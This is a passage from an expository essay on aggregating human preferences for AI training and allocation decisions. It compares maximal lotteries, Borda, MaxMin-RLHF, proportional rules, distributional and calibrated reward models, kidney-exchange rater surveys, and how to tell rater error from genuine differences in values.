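The 1.25 is β/4, the curve's slope at its midpoint, where it is steepest. The 0.49 is σ(β) − ½, the curve's height above one half when the score difference is 1. Averaging over raters turns the probability into the win rate and each score into an average utility, and the inequalities still hold.

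A maximal lottery, the random choice that no option beats on average, wins at least half the time against any option, including the one with the highest average utility. Put the lottery in place of *x* and that best option in place of *y*. The middle term is then at least zero, so 1.25 times the lottery's average utility must be at least 0.49 times the best one. The best average is therefore at most about 2.5 times the lottery's. For any β, the limit is

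$$\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

The Borda winner is the option that does best on average against all the others, and it can still lose a direct comparison with the best option. The proof therefore has to compare both with an average opponent, which uses the inequalities twice and squares the limit.

| β | Maximal lottery | Borda (upper bound) |
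|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25 |

Borda's actual worst case may be lower than its upper bound. Gölz and colleagues prove only that, for large β, the worst case is at least about β, twice the maximal lottery's. A β of 4.6 means that a rater choosing between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0 picks the worse one 1% of the time. At that noise level, they consider the lottery's worst case of 2.34 "quite reasonable".

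With one vote per rater and many options, no rule can guarantee a better ratio than the maximal lottery's. The proof uses a population like the one in the grant example. At β = 5, suppose 19.9% of raters score option *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80.1% score *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority votes for *a* 99% of the time, and the majority votes against it 62% of the time, so *a* gets half the votes against every other option. The other options tie with one another because every rater is indifferent between them.

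The votes therefore don't distinguish *a* from the other options, although its average utility is 0.199 and every other option's is 0.080. With 100 options, a rule can do no better than guess, which finds *a* 1% of the time, so the average utility of *a* is 2.45 times what the rule achieves on average. This ratio rises to its limit of 2.53 as the majority's preference gets weaker, the minority gets smaller and the number of options grows.

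If each rater votes more than once, a rule could detect that the same few people keep choosing *a*. But Gölz and colleagues adjust the population so that *a* narrowly loses to every other option. The limit still holds for any rule that gives such an option no more than an equal share of the probability, including Borda and maximal lotteries.

The maximal lottery can meet its guarantee without finding the highest average. In the grant example at β = 10, about 58% of votes go against including the information. With only two options, the lottery therefore always leaves it out, as Borda does. An advocate of counting strength would call that the wrong answer even though it satisfies the bound.

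### Training that stays close to a reference model

The maximal lottery's bound still holds under the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, known as the reference model. Nash learning has the same bound relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the reference model. But Gölz and colleagues show that the worst case for ordinary reward-model training can grow exponentially with β.

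Some illustrative numbers at β = 5 show how their construction works. There are three responses:

| Raters | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

Response *c* is by far the best, but the reference model almost never produces it, and produces *a* and *b* equally often. In the comparison data, *c* appears 150 times as often as *a* or *b*, so nearly every vote on *a* or *b* compares it with *c*. Response *a* wins 3.2% of the time, and *b* wins 3.6% because a few raters love it.

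The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*. When raters compare the two directly, 71% choose *a*, but these comparisons are too rare to affect the fit much. Training can't move far enough from the reference model to produce *c* often, so it shifts almost all the probability to *b*, which has less than a sixth of *a*'s average utility. At β = 10, with *a* worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of 0.03% and even more lopsided comparisons, the ratio exceeds 300, while the maximal lottery's limit is 5.

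The cause is a mismatch between the responses raters compare and the responses the model can choose. One score per response cannot reproduce all three win rates, so the fit is less accurate on the rare pair, and the reference model then makes that pair the only one that matters. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the result can be when developers draw the compared responses from the reference model. They prove that the ratio has no limit if the choice of one response in a pair can depend on the other. These worst cases may not describe ordinary training. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up, co-written by Haghtalab, whose subtitle is *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

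### Asking raters for more

The impossibility results apply to anonymous votes between two options, with no restriction on the scores behind the votes. Researchers have tried assuming more about the scores, asking raters different questions, and recording more than the raters' answers.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show that one comparison per rater can be enough if each rater's score for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features and the squares of each rater's weights add up to 1. The developer must also be able to produce a pair of responses that differ in any chosen mix of features.

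Suppose the features are detail and warmth. The developer shows each rater a pair of responses that differ in a random direction, such as more detail with slightly less warmth, and records which direction the rater prefers. Averaged over all directions, a rater's choices point in the direction of that rater's weights, with equal strength for every rater. The average over all raters therefore points in the direction of the average weights, which rank responses by average utility.

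Requiring each rater's squared weights to add up to 1 puts all raters on a common scale. If 60% of raters care only about detail and 40% only about warmth, the average weights are 0.6 for detail and 0.4 for warmth, so detail counts for more. If the raters who want warmth care twice as much, the averages should be 0.6 and 0.8, but every vote would be the same.

Even under these assumptions, one comparison per rater doesn't show how widely utilities vary. In one hypothetical population, half the raters want more detail, half want less, and nobody cares about warmth. In another, preferences point evenly in all directions. Any pair of responses splits both populations 50–50, but asking each rater two questions can distinguish them. If one question offers more detail and more warmth, and the other offers more detail and less warmth, everyone in the first population accepts both offers or rejects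 both, while only half the raters in the second do.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater reveal the whole distribution of weights, and that one is enough if raters respond only when their preference is strong. According to Halpern and colleagues, Keertana Chidambaram and co-authors reached a similar result for raters whose votes follow the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who knew the whole distribution could choose a response that everyone scores at 2 over one that half score at 3 and half at 1, even though the averages are equal. These theorems assume idealised raters. Saravanan and colleagues point out that they ask a more basic question, which is whether a split vote reflects lasting differences at all.

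Another approach is to show raters three options and ask for the best. Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri and co-authors prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) that best-of-three choices can show whether raters' scores for different options rise and fall together, which votes on pairs can't. Suppose the options are two similar jokes and a plain answer, and raters split 50–50 on every pair. If raters judge each option separately, each is the favourite of a third of them. If people who like one joke also like the other, the plain answer is the favourite of half, and the jokes share the rest. The proof assumes a model of how raters form their scores, and it doesn't show that people answer three-way questions as the model assumes. Best-of-three choices also don't by themselves provide a common unit for strength of preference, because someone who always picks their favourite would make the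 same choices if they cared ten times as much about everything.

Response times might measure strength more directly, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person comparing two options gathers evidence that fluctuates at random but drifts towards the option they prefer, at a speed *v* equal to the difference between their scores. They decide when the running total first reaches a threshold, *b* for one option or −*b* for the other. If one ignores the times, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2*b*. With *b* = 1:

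| Score difference | Chance of choosing the preferred option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | almost 100% | 0.17 |

Doubling the strength of a preference from 3 to 6 hardly changes the votes, but it halves the decision time. Echenique and colleagues weight each vote by a function of its response time and prove that the weighted votes average out to the mean score difference. They estimate the threshold from how common very fast answers are, and their method needs only one anonymous choice per rater.

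The method works only if every rater has the same threshold. A more cautious rater will answer more slowly, and the method will treat that caution as weaker preference. The weights also depend heavily on speed. With *b* = 1, an answer after 0.1 units of time has a weight of 9, compared with 1 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after a full unit. Careless clicks would therefore add a lot of noise, and raters who knew the formula could multiply their influence by answering immediately.

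Some evidence for this approach comes from human data as well as simulations. Echenique and colleagues used existing data from an experiment in which people chose between money sooner and more money later. Their method did as well as one given the threshold in advance, while a method based on choices alone stopped improving at a fixed level of error. Raters who judge chatbot responses have a harder task and may spend most of their time reading. Standard preference datasets don't record response times, although Echenique and colleagues say that recording them would take little effort.

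*Time will tell* (2018), an earlier economics paper, presented response times as a new way to measure the strength of preference that utilitarianism relies on. Its tools also work if each person decides without noise and takes longer over close decisions. They need fewer assumptions about how scores vary, but still assume that decision time is linked to strength of preference.

### Whose intensity counts

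Counting strength of preference gives power to raters with extreme scores. If 5% of raters put an option 20 points above its rival and the other 95% put it 1 point below, the average favours the 5%. On a political question, those raters may be fanatics rather than people with a lot to lose, a danger that Siththaranjan and colleagues warned of. Harsanyi addressed a related worry by excluding antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. A developer who has only votes can't do this, because votes don't reveal motives.

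Raters also have a reason to exaggerate. If they report scores between 0 and 1, they can often gain by giving a 1 to the option they want and a 0 to its main rival. If everyone does this, the scores no longer measure strength of preference.

One way to limit extreme scores is to rescale them so that each rater's worst option gets a 0 and their best gets a 1. But this can erase the differences in strength that utilitarians want to count. The grant example has only two options, so each opponent's mild preference becomes a full point, the same as each supporter's urgent one. The information then loses by 0.8 to 0.2, as it would in a majority vote.

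With more options, rescaling makes the result depend on which options are included. Suppose that in the five-rater example B is a good compromise and leads A by 0.94 to 0.60. If an option D that nobody wants is added, the three raters who prefer A score it at 0, like C. The other two dislike D so much that it would be at −9 on their original scale. Rescaling sets their score for D to 0 and raises their score for A from 0 to 0.9. A's average rises to 0.96, ahead of B's 0.94. Majoritarians object to Borda because it allows the same kind of reversal.

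Gölz and colleagues require scores to lie between 0 and 1 but don't rescale them to fill that range, so a rater who finds all the options about equally good has little influence. This is closer to the utilitarian idea, but it assumes the scores are already on a common scale, which can't be confirmed from votes. Their ratios also need a meaningful zero. In the example with 100 options, adding 1 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the ratio from 2.45 to 1.11.

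Utilitarians can reply that the comparison is unavoidable. Majority rule also makes a judgment about strength, because it treats a mild preference and a desperate one as equal, and that judgment is hard to defend in the grant example. Sen's argument for rough comparisons also helps there, because the information ranks higher on any plausible scale.

This view helps less with the five raters. If B is a poor compromise, A leads by 0.60 to 0.46. But B overtakes A if the two raters who prefer B care more than 1.35 times as much as their scores imply. Nobody can compare other people's feelings that precisely, so a careful utilitarian would have to leave the winner undecided or find evidence other than votes.

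That evidence would have to concern the people the decision affects. The college chatbot's customers vote on answers they will use themselves, so the strength of their preferences is some evidence of what they stand to gain. In the kidney survey, 289 people judged hypothetical patients. Some may have felt strongly that heavy drinkers should come last, but Harsanyi's argument is no reason to give special weight to strong opinions about how other people should be treated. A utilitarian would want to know how much each patient would gain from a transplant, and the survey collected no data on that.

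## The view that minorities should keep a share of influence

Suppose a chatbot serves a population in which the same 60% outvote the same 40% on every question. A rule that always picks one winner can give the 40% nothing, no matter how many questions come up. Counting strength of preference helps the 40% only if they care more than the majority does.

Some researchers therefore want minorities to keep some influence, either a share that matches their size or enough to guarantee them a tolerable result. In the five-rater example, where three raters put A first and two put B first, a proportional rule would choose A 60% of the time and B 40%.

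The simplest proportional rule, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, draws one rater at random and selects that person's first choice. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this rule is more stable than a winner-takes-all rule. If support for an option falls from 51% to 49%, a winner-takes-all rule stops choosing it, while a random draw chooses it two percentage points less often.

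### A guarantee for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person.

The method first sorts raters into groups. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their votes, retrains each reward model on its group's votes, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model. At each training step, it finds the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original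 model. The average covers all prompts, so a group can lose on one question and gain on another.

In a first experiment, GPT-2, a small language model, learned to write film reviews for simulated raters, 80% of whom wanted positive reviews and 20% of whom wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. The worst-off-group method produced reviews that were both positive and short, but this is an easy case because the two preferences don't conflict.

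A second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, a single reward model predicted 71.6% of the first group's votes but only 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than guessing. The researchers then measured how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. These are averages over three pairs of groups:

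| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off-group method | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, groups of equal size | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

The last row makes the method look better than it should. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the two group rewards from an evenly split population, so the fair comparison is with the middle row. In that row, the method gains about four points for the second group and one for the first. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the test used only 50 prompts.

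A bigger problem is that the objective contains no group sizes and compares scores that may not be comparable. If B is a poor compromise for the same five raters, the three who prefer A might score A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other two might score them at 0, 1 and 0.9. The table shows which mixture of answers is best for the worst-off group, ignoring the penalty for changing the model, and how that mixture responds to some changes.

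| Scores and groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| The second group is one rater in a thousand | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| Subtract 0.5 from all the second group's scores | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Double all the second group's scores | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| Add a third group, one rater in a hundred, who scores C at 1 and the rest at 0 | 47% | 5% | 48% |

In the last row, one rater in a thousand moves C from never to nearly half the time, the same result that 40% of raters get. If the developer had asked for two groups instead of three, that person would have joined the second group and had almost no influence. The number of groups the developer asks for can therefore affect the result more than thousands of votes.

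Subtracting 0.5 from all of a group's scores changes no predicted vote, so each group's reward model has its own arbitrary zero. Finding the worst-off group requires a common zero, though ranking answers by average utility does not. A developer could set each group's zero at the score of the original model's answers, but the method would then protect the group that has improved least, which may not be the worst-off group.

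Under a minimum guarantee, a group that cares twice as much about everything loses influence, because it seems twice as well off when it gets what it wants. In the grant example, this hurts the people the guarantee should protect. Suppose low-income students score the answer with the grant information at 1 and the answer without it at 0, while the high-income majority scores them at 0 and 0.1. The majority can never score above 0.1, so it is nearly always the worst-off group, and the best mixture includes the information only 9% of the time. A sensible guarantee would have to be based on how people's lives are going, which votes on chatbot answers don't measure.

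*MPO* (2025), a later paper on combining diverse preferences, describes this kind of training as unstable and compute-intensive because it has to balance competing objectives and train several reward models.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Random dictatorship avoids comparing scores, but it requires each rater's first choice, and pairwise votes may not show how many people put each option first. Suppose half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50, and nobody puts B first. If instead half ranks B over A over C and the other half ranks C over A over B, every pair still splits 50–50, but half the population puts B first.

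This ambiguity limits any method that uses only pooled votes. If raters split evenly on every pair of *m* options, some option must get a probability of 1/*m* or less, even though half the raters might rank it first. So no such method can guarantee every group more than 2/*m* of its proportional share, which is 20% with ten options.

Kim and colleagues work with what the votes do reveal. Raters who put an option first vote for it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed the option's lowest win rate. This gives each option a ceiling. Their method then chooses each option with a probability proportional to its ceiling:

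$$\text{probability of } x = \frac{c_x}{\sum_z c_z}, \qquad c_x = \min_{z\neq x} p_{xz}$$

In the five-rater example, A's lowest win rate is 0.6, B's is 0.4 and C's is zero. The ceilings add up to 1, so they must be the actual shares, and the method chooses A 60% of the time and B 40%. The 23 voters from the earlier example, whose majorities form a cycle, are harder:

| Option | Voters who rank it first | Ceiling | Probability | In the maximal lottery |
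|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 35% | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Y | 39% | 48% | 38% | 64% |
| Z | 26% | 43% | 34% | 9% |

Here the ceilings add up to 1.26, so every option is guaranteed at least 1/1.26, or 79%, of its proportional share. X gets exactly this minimum, while Z gets more than its proportional share because it does well in comparisons even among people who don't rank it first. A developer can compute this guarantee from the votes alone.

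The method satisfies two standard axioms: moving an option up in some rankings never lowers its probability, and an option that everyone ranks below some other option gets zero probability. It also satisfies two new axioms, which require that each option's probability be at least some fraction of the share of raters who rank it first, and that no group with a shared first choice can gain more than a limited amount by lying about its preferences. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries fail both new axioms, since they can give zero probability to an option that almost half of raters rank first.

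The ceilings limit how much a group can gain by lying. A group that always votes for its favourite can't raise that option's ceiling any further. It can only lower its rivals' ceilings by misreporting how it ranks them, and not below the share of other raters who put each rival first. A group with a share *w* of the population therefore can't push its favourite's probability above (1 + *w*)/2, and it usually gains much less. In the 23-voter example, two people could make Z win outright under ranked pairs by pretending to prefer X to Y. With the ceilings, the same lie raises Z's probability from 34.5% to 37.0%. In the five-rater example, neither group can gain anything by lying.

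No rule can protect every group's share and also always choose the majority winner. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts probability towards the option with the highest ceiling. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. The first column of results shows how often raters prefer the chosen film to a random one. The second shows the probability given to the worst-treated group's favourite film, divided by that group's share.

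| Method | Wins against a random film | Worst-treated group's fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

A random film would win 50% of the time by definition, so the proportional method keeps only about a third of ordinary RLHF's advantage, but every group gets at least half of its share, give or take a point. The ceilings alone guaranteed only about 26%, because they averaged 0.189, while 20 shares that add up to 1 average 0.05. In simulations of groups that misreport, the average gain in probability was 0.061 for ordinary RLHF and 0.012 for Nash learning, but below 0.001 for a slightly sharpened version of the proportional method.

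The results for language models are weaker. On questions about favourite colours, with ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated raters, the worst-treated group got 9% of its share. It got nothing under direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on votes without a separate reward model. On realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying the votes and classifying the answers, the worst-treated group got 14% and 50% of its share for two kinds of preference, compared with 13% and 38% under direct preference optimisation.

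Proportional rules also ignore everything below a rater's first choice. Suppose again that half the population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks them in reverse, and that everyone scores their first choice at 1, B at 0.9 and their last choice at 0. Random dictatorship never chooses B and gives everyone an expected score of 0.5, so every rater would prefer a guaranteed B at 0.9. Kim and colleagues leave the use of lower-ranked preferences to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a proportional rule can give each side its share of wins and still leave both sides worse off than if it had chosen B.

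### Patients' weights from a random rater

The second kidney study gives dissenting raters influence in a different way. Freedman took the votes from the original survey and fitted a model that economists use to estimate how consumers value products. Each rater has three personal weights, for a patient being 30 rather than 70, rarely drinking, and having no cancer. A patient's score is the sum of the weights that apply, plus noise. The weights vary between raters according to a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, which the fit chooses to maximise

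$$\sum_{\text{raters } r}\log\, \mathbb{E}_{w\sim N(\mu,\Sigma)}\Big[\prod_{\text{votes of } r} P_w(\text{vote})\Big]$$

The formula multiplies the terms for all 28 of a rater's votes before averaging over possible weights *w*, so the fit uses patterns in each rater's answers that the pooled fit discarded. The covariance also shows whether people who care a lot about age tend to care less about drinking.

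Whenever a patient–donor pair enters the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from this distribution and uses them to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represent the preferences of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's. As before, the scores only break ties.

Freedman compared this with two other versions, running each 50 times for five simulated years of daily matching. The main measure was a patient's rank, from 1 (best) to 8, in the order of profiles implied by the weights drawn for the donor's pair.

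| Weights | Median of the average rank | Which patients got kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | 4.06 | All profiles about equally often |
| One list from the pooled fit | 3.66 | Popular profiles much more often |
| New draw for each pair | 3.24 | Between the other two |

All three versions matched about 62% of patients, so sampling didn't reduce the number of transplants. The improvement in rank is less informative, because the drawn weights determine the ranks and only the sampling version uses those weights to choose matches. That version was almost certain to do best. The single list, which didn't use the drawn weights, still achieved about half of the improvement over equal weights. A better test would leave some raters out of the fit and measure how well the matches satisfy their votes.

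The normal distribution may also misrepresent groups. If most raters strongly penalise heavy drinking and a minority doesn't penalise it at all, the distribution will put many draws between the two groups, where there are few raters. It can also put some draws in the tail, where the weights favour heavy drinkers, a view that perhaps no rater holds.

### Reward models that record disagreement

For language models, the closest counterpart is the distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues. In one version, each response's scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts

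$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

A response that divides raters wins or loses comparisons less decisively than its average score would suggest, so the fitted model gives it a larger σ. The other version spreads probability over a fixed set of possible scores, so it can represent two separate groups of raters.

In the earlier simulation where raters split into two camps over options above 0.8, the method correctly estimated much wider spreads for those options. On Anthropic's data, differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in the bell-curve version's scores when helpfulness and harmlessness votes were combined, well below the figure for either criterion alone. The other version's figures followed the same pattern but were lower, at 63% for helpfulness, 53% for harmlessness and 41% for both together. A percentage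 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it, since 53% came from the combined votes in the bell-curve version but from harmlessness votes alone in the other.

Detecting a divided population gives the minority influence only if the developer acts on it. Siththaranjan and colleagues judged each response by the bottom 1% of its estimated scores. In the version with a fixed set of scores, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the reward model scored the harmful response higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The rate for an ordinary reward model was 25.1%.

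This works like a veto, which makes sense when the objection is that a response is dangerous. It can also work against the minority. In the earlier grant example, 80% of raters score the information at −0.1 and 20% at 1.0, compared with 0 for leaving it out. A bell curve with the same mean and spread has its bottom 1% below −0.90, although nobody scores the information lower than −0.1. The minority's high scores widen the curve so much that the information would lose to leaving it out.

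In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train several reward models and give each a weight. They aim for what they call pairwise calibration, where, for every pair *x* and *y*, the total weight of the models that prefer *x* to *y* matches the share of raters who do. Two models are enough for the five raters. One ranks A over B over C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks B over C over A and has a weight of 0.4.

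Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, but a small set can come close. If a developer could copy the preferences of *k* randomly chosen raters, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4*k*), however large the population. With 25 raters, that bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of at most ten percentage points.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can drop extreme reward models without losing much calibration. A model counts as extreme if it disagrees with a random rater much more often than the best possible model would. The developer sets the cutoff, and so controls how small a minority can be and still count. Suppose two groups have exactly opposite preferences and the developer drops any model that disagrees more than five times as often as the best one. If the minority is 30% of raters, its model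 is kept, because it disagrees 70% of the time and the majority's model 30%. If the minority is only 10%, the rates are 90% and 10%, so its model is dropped. The cutoff protects users from fringe views, but because it depends only on rates of disagreement, it can also exclude unpopular views that deserve a hearing.

In practice, the researchers train the reward models one after another, each on the errors left by the earlier ones, which requires several votes on each pair. On four datasets, sets of only two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single reward model that always picks one response could. This benchmark is easy to beat on one of the datasets, MultiPref, where the average majority is 63%. For a pair with that split, always choosing the majority's response gives a squared error of 0.137, while two exactly opposite reward models with equal weights would get 0.017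 without any information about raters' values. The Reddit summaries are a stronger test because their average majority is 84%, so two opposite models would do worse than always choosing the majority's response. The trained models did rank new responses differently from one another, but this doesn't show that each one represents a point of view that some raters hold.

The problem of unknown first choices also affects pairwise calibration. In the population that splits 50–50 on every pair, one perfectly calibrated set of models would never rank B first, and another would rank B first half the time. A developer who samples from the set would treat B's supporters very differently depending on which set training produced.

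### Decisions that bind everyone

With sampling, identical patients waiting for a kidney can get different results. A 70-year-old who rarely drinks might get one because the exchange happened to draw weights that give little importance to age. A week later, with another draw, an identical patient might lose to a younger one. Neither patient did anything to deserve the difference, and the exchange would have to explain that it came from a randomly selected stranger's opinions.

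Lotteries have a serious case in their favour. When two people have equally strong claims to something indivisible, an equal chance recognises both claims, whereas a fixed ranking gives one of them no chance. An exchange with equal weights already breaks ties at random, so the choice is among different kinds of lottery and a list under which the 70-year-old loses every tie to a 30-year-old heavy drinker.

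But this argument supports equal chances for patients, and sampling raters' values doesn't provide them, because a patient's chances then depend on how many raters favour people with that profile. If the 70-year-old and the heavy drinker have equal claims, a coin flip is fairer than a draw that favours one of them. If one claim is stronger, it is hard to see why the weaker one should sometimes win.

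The best defence of sampling is that people disagree about whose claim is stronger, and a random draw gives each of them a share of the authority to decide. This is fair to the raters over many decisions, since after a thousand close matches, those with a minority view will have seen their values prevail in some. But each patient may have only one chance, so sampling is easier to justify for a chatbot's story ideas, where users make many requests with little at stake, than for a transplant. A transplant exchange that used sampling would also have to commit to each draw in advance, or staff could keep drawing until they got the result they wanted.

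Sampling answers in proportion to raters' views also reproduces the raters' mistakes. If 20% of raters are wrong about a drug dose, the chatbot will give a dangerous answer to one user in five. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested or sensitive topics, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

### A model for each user

Many conflicts between raters disappear if each user can have a different answer. One person can get a short reply and another a detailed one, and the low-income students can read about the Pell Grant while the others skip it. According to the social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues, developers have too little data per person to train a separate model for every user. They instead estimate a few numbers for each user from a handful of choices and use those numbers to adjust a shared model. A developer with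 a calibrated set of reward models can also train a language model on each and let users pick the one that suits them.

Personalisation works when an answer mainly affects the person who asked for it. It can't settle who gets a kidney, what a forum's moderation rules should be, or whether a chatbot should help one user deceive another, because other people have to live with the result. Even when only the user is affected, their preferences may be a poor guide. A student who has never heard of the Pell Grant can't ask to read about it, and a system that infers preferences from past choices might treat that as a lack of interest. The survey also warns that personalised models could narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold, which is one reason the 2025 paper on calibration favours a small set of models over one per user.

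New users are a further difficulty because a system has no data about them. It gives them a default, which the developer has to learn from other people's votes.

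## How much rater disagreement is error and how much is difference in values

Suppose 30% of raters vote against the majority. If they clicked carelessly or misread the question, dropping their votes or giving them less weight brings the learned scores closer to what everyone wants, including those raters. But if they want something different, doing so removes their preferences from the result.

Treating error as a difference in values is also a mistake, because a proportional rule would then reproduce careless votes as if they were preferences.

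### Three ways to tell them apart

A developer can ask the same rater again, check whether a rater or a whole group takes the same side on related questions, and ask for reasons. Take a rater who gives the kidney to a 70-year-old who rarely drinks over a 30-year-old who drank heavily before diagnosis:

| What lies behind the vote | Asked again | Related questions | Reason, if honest |
|---|---|---|---|
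| Random clicking | Same answer half the time | No pattern | None |
| A close call | Sometimes changes | Weak pattern | Points on both sides |
| A mistaken belief about how former drinkers fare after a transplant | Same answer | Same side | The belief |
| A misreading, such as thinking the patient still drinks | Same answer | Same side | The misreading |
| The view that people should answer for their past choices | Same answer | Same side | The principle |

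Asking raters repeated and related questions can identify random clicking, but it can't distinguish misreadings, mistaken beliefs and differences in values. Checking whether disagreement follows age, gender or politics can't reliably separate error from values either, because a whole group can share a misreading or mistaken belief, and people within a group can have different values. Asking raters for their reasons can distinguish the three, but people sometimes invent reasons afterwards, and having to explain a choice can change it.

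### Asking the same people again

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the traits and which patient appeared on the left, so that people would not recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer. Participants went against their own usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

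These rates give a rough idea of how much disagreement is lasting. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on two occasions 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. In an evenly split population, two different raters disagree 50% of the time. The extra 18 points, or 36% of the disagreement, come from lasting differences between people. If everyone wavers equally, the shares are:

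| How often raters depart from their usual answer | Lasting share, votes split 50–50 | Lasting share, votes split 70–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 77% | 73% |
| 20% | 36% | 24% |

Most disagreement on an easy pair would come from lasting differences between raters, while most disagreement on a hard pair would come from raters wavering in their own answers. Wavering may account for a larger share in ordinary datasets, because the raters studied here were probably more careful than typical paid raters. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed every attention check, and only 404 of those completed at least three sessions.

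People changed their answers more when they found the choice difficult and when they took more traits into account, so wavering isn't always carelessness. Some also relied more on their most important trait as the sessions went on. This could be because they were getting tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or because they were working out what they believed, which would favor the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

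Personalised models don't solve this problem. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, the models' error rate on new choices was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable ones.

### Answers without a preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when a survey asked them the same political question at different times. This suggested that many of them had no stable opinion. Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, later explained such answers as attempts to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same thing happens when people rate chatbots. They place answers on a spectrum according to how much information they carry about the rater's values:

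- Non-attitudes carry none, because the rater has no preference.
- Constructed preferences carry some. The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out, so a change of wording can change the answer.
- Genuine preferences carry the most, although some are still only half formed.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat measurement artifacts, such as a high score for a response the rater hasn't read, as a separate problem with the survey. Their diagnostics compare answers to the same question asked at different times, in different wordings and in different orders. They also compare answers to different questions about the same value. None of these comparisons would detect that two raters consistently read "helpful" differently, one as informative and the other as emotionally supportive. To detect such differences, they recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups.

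They applied the approach to two datasets of ratings, including PRISM, in which people score a chatbot's replies. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

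The researchers acknowledge that these aren't estimates of how common each type is, because they looked only at inconsistent answers. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those 4 was a non-attitude. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a preference that would explain the scores.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

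For four other pairs, one researcher decided which prompt was more harmful, and the team treated ratings that clearly departed from that order as likely non-attitudes. In one pair, both prompts asked which household objects people use to injure themselves, but only one added that the writer wanted to avoid the risks. About 11% of raters scored the prompt with that reassurance as clearly more harmful. They may not have been paying attention, or they may believe that people add such phrases to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that unusual values could explain such answers.

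### Who loses influence when inconsistent raters are removed

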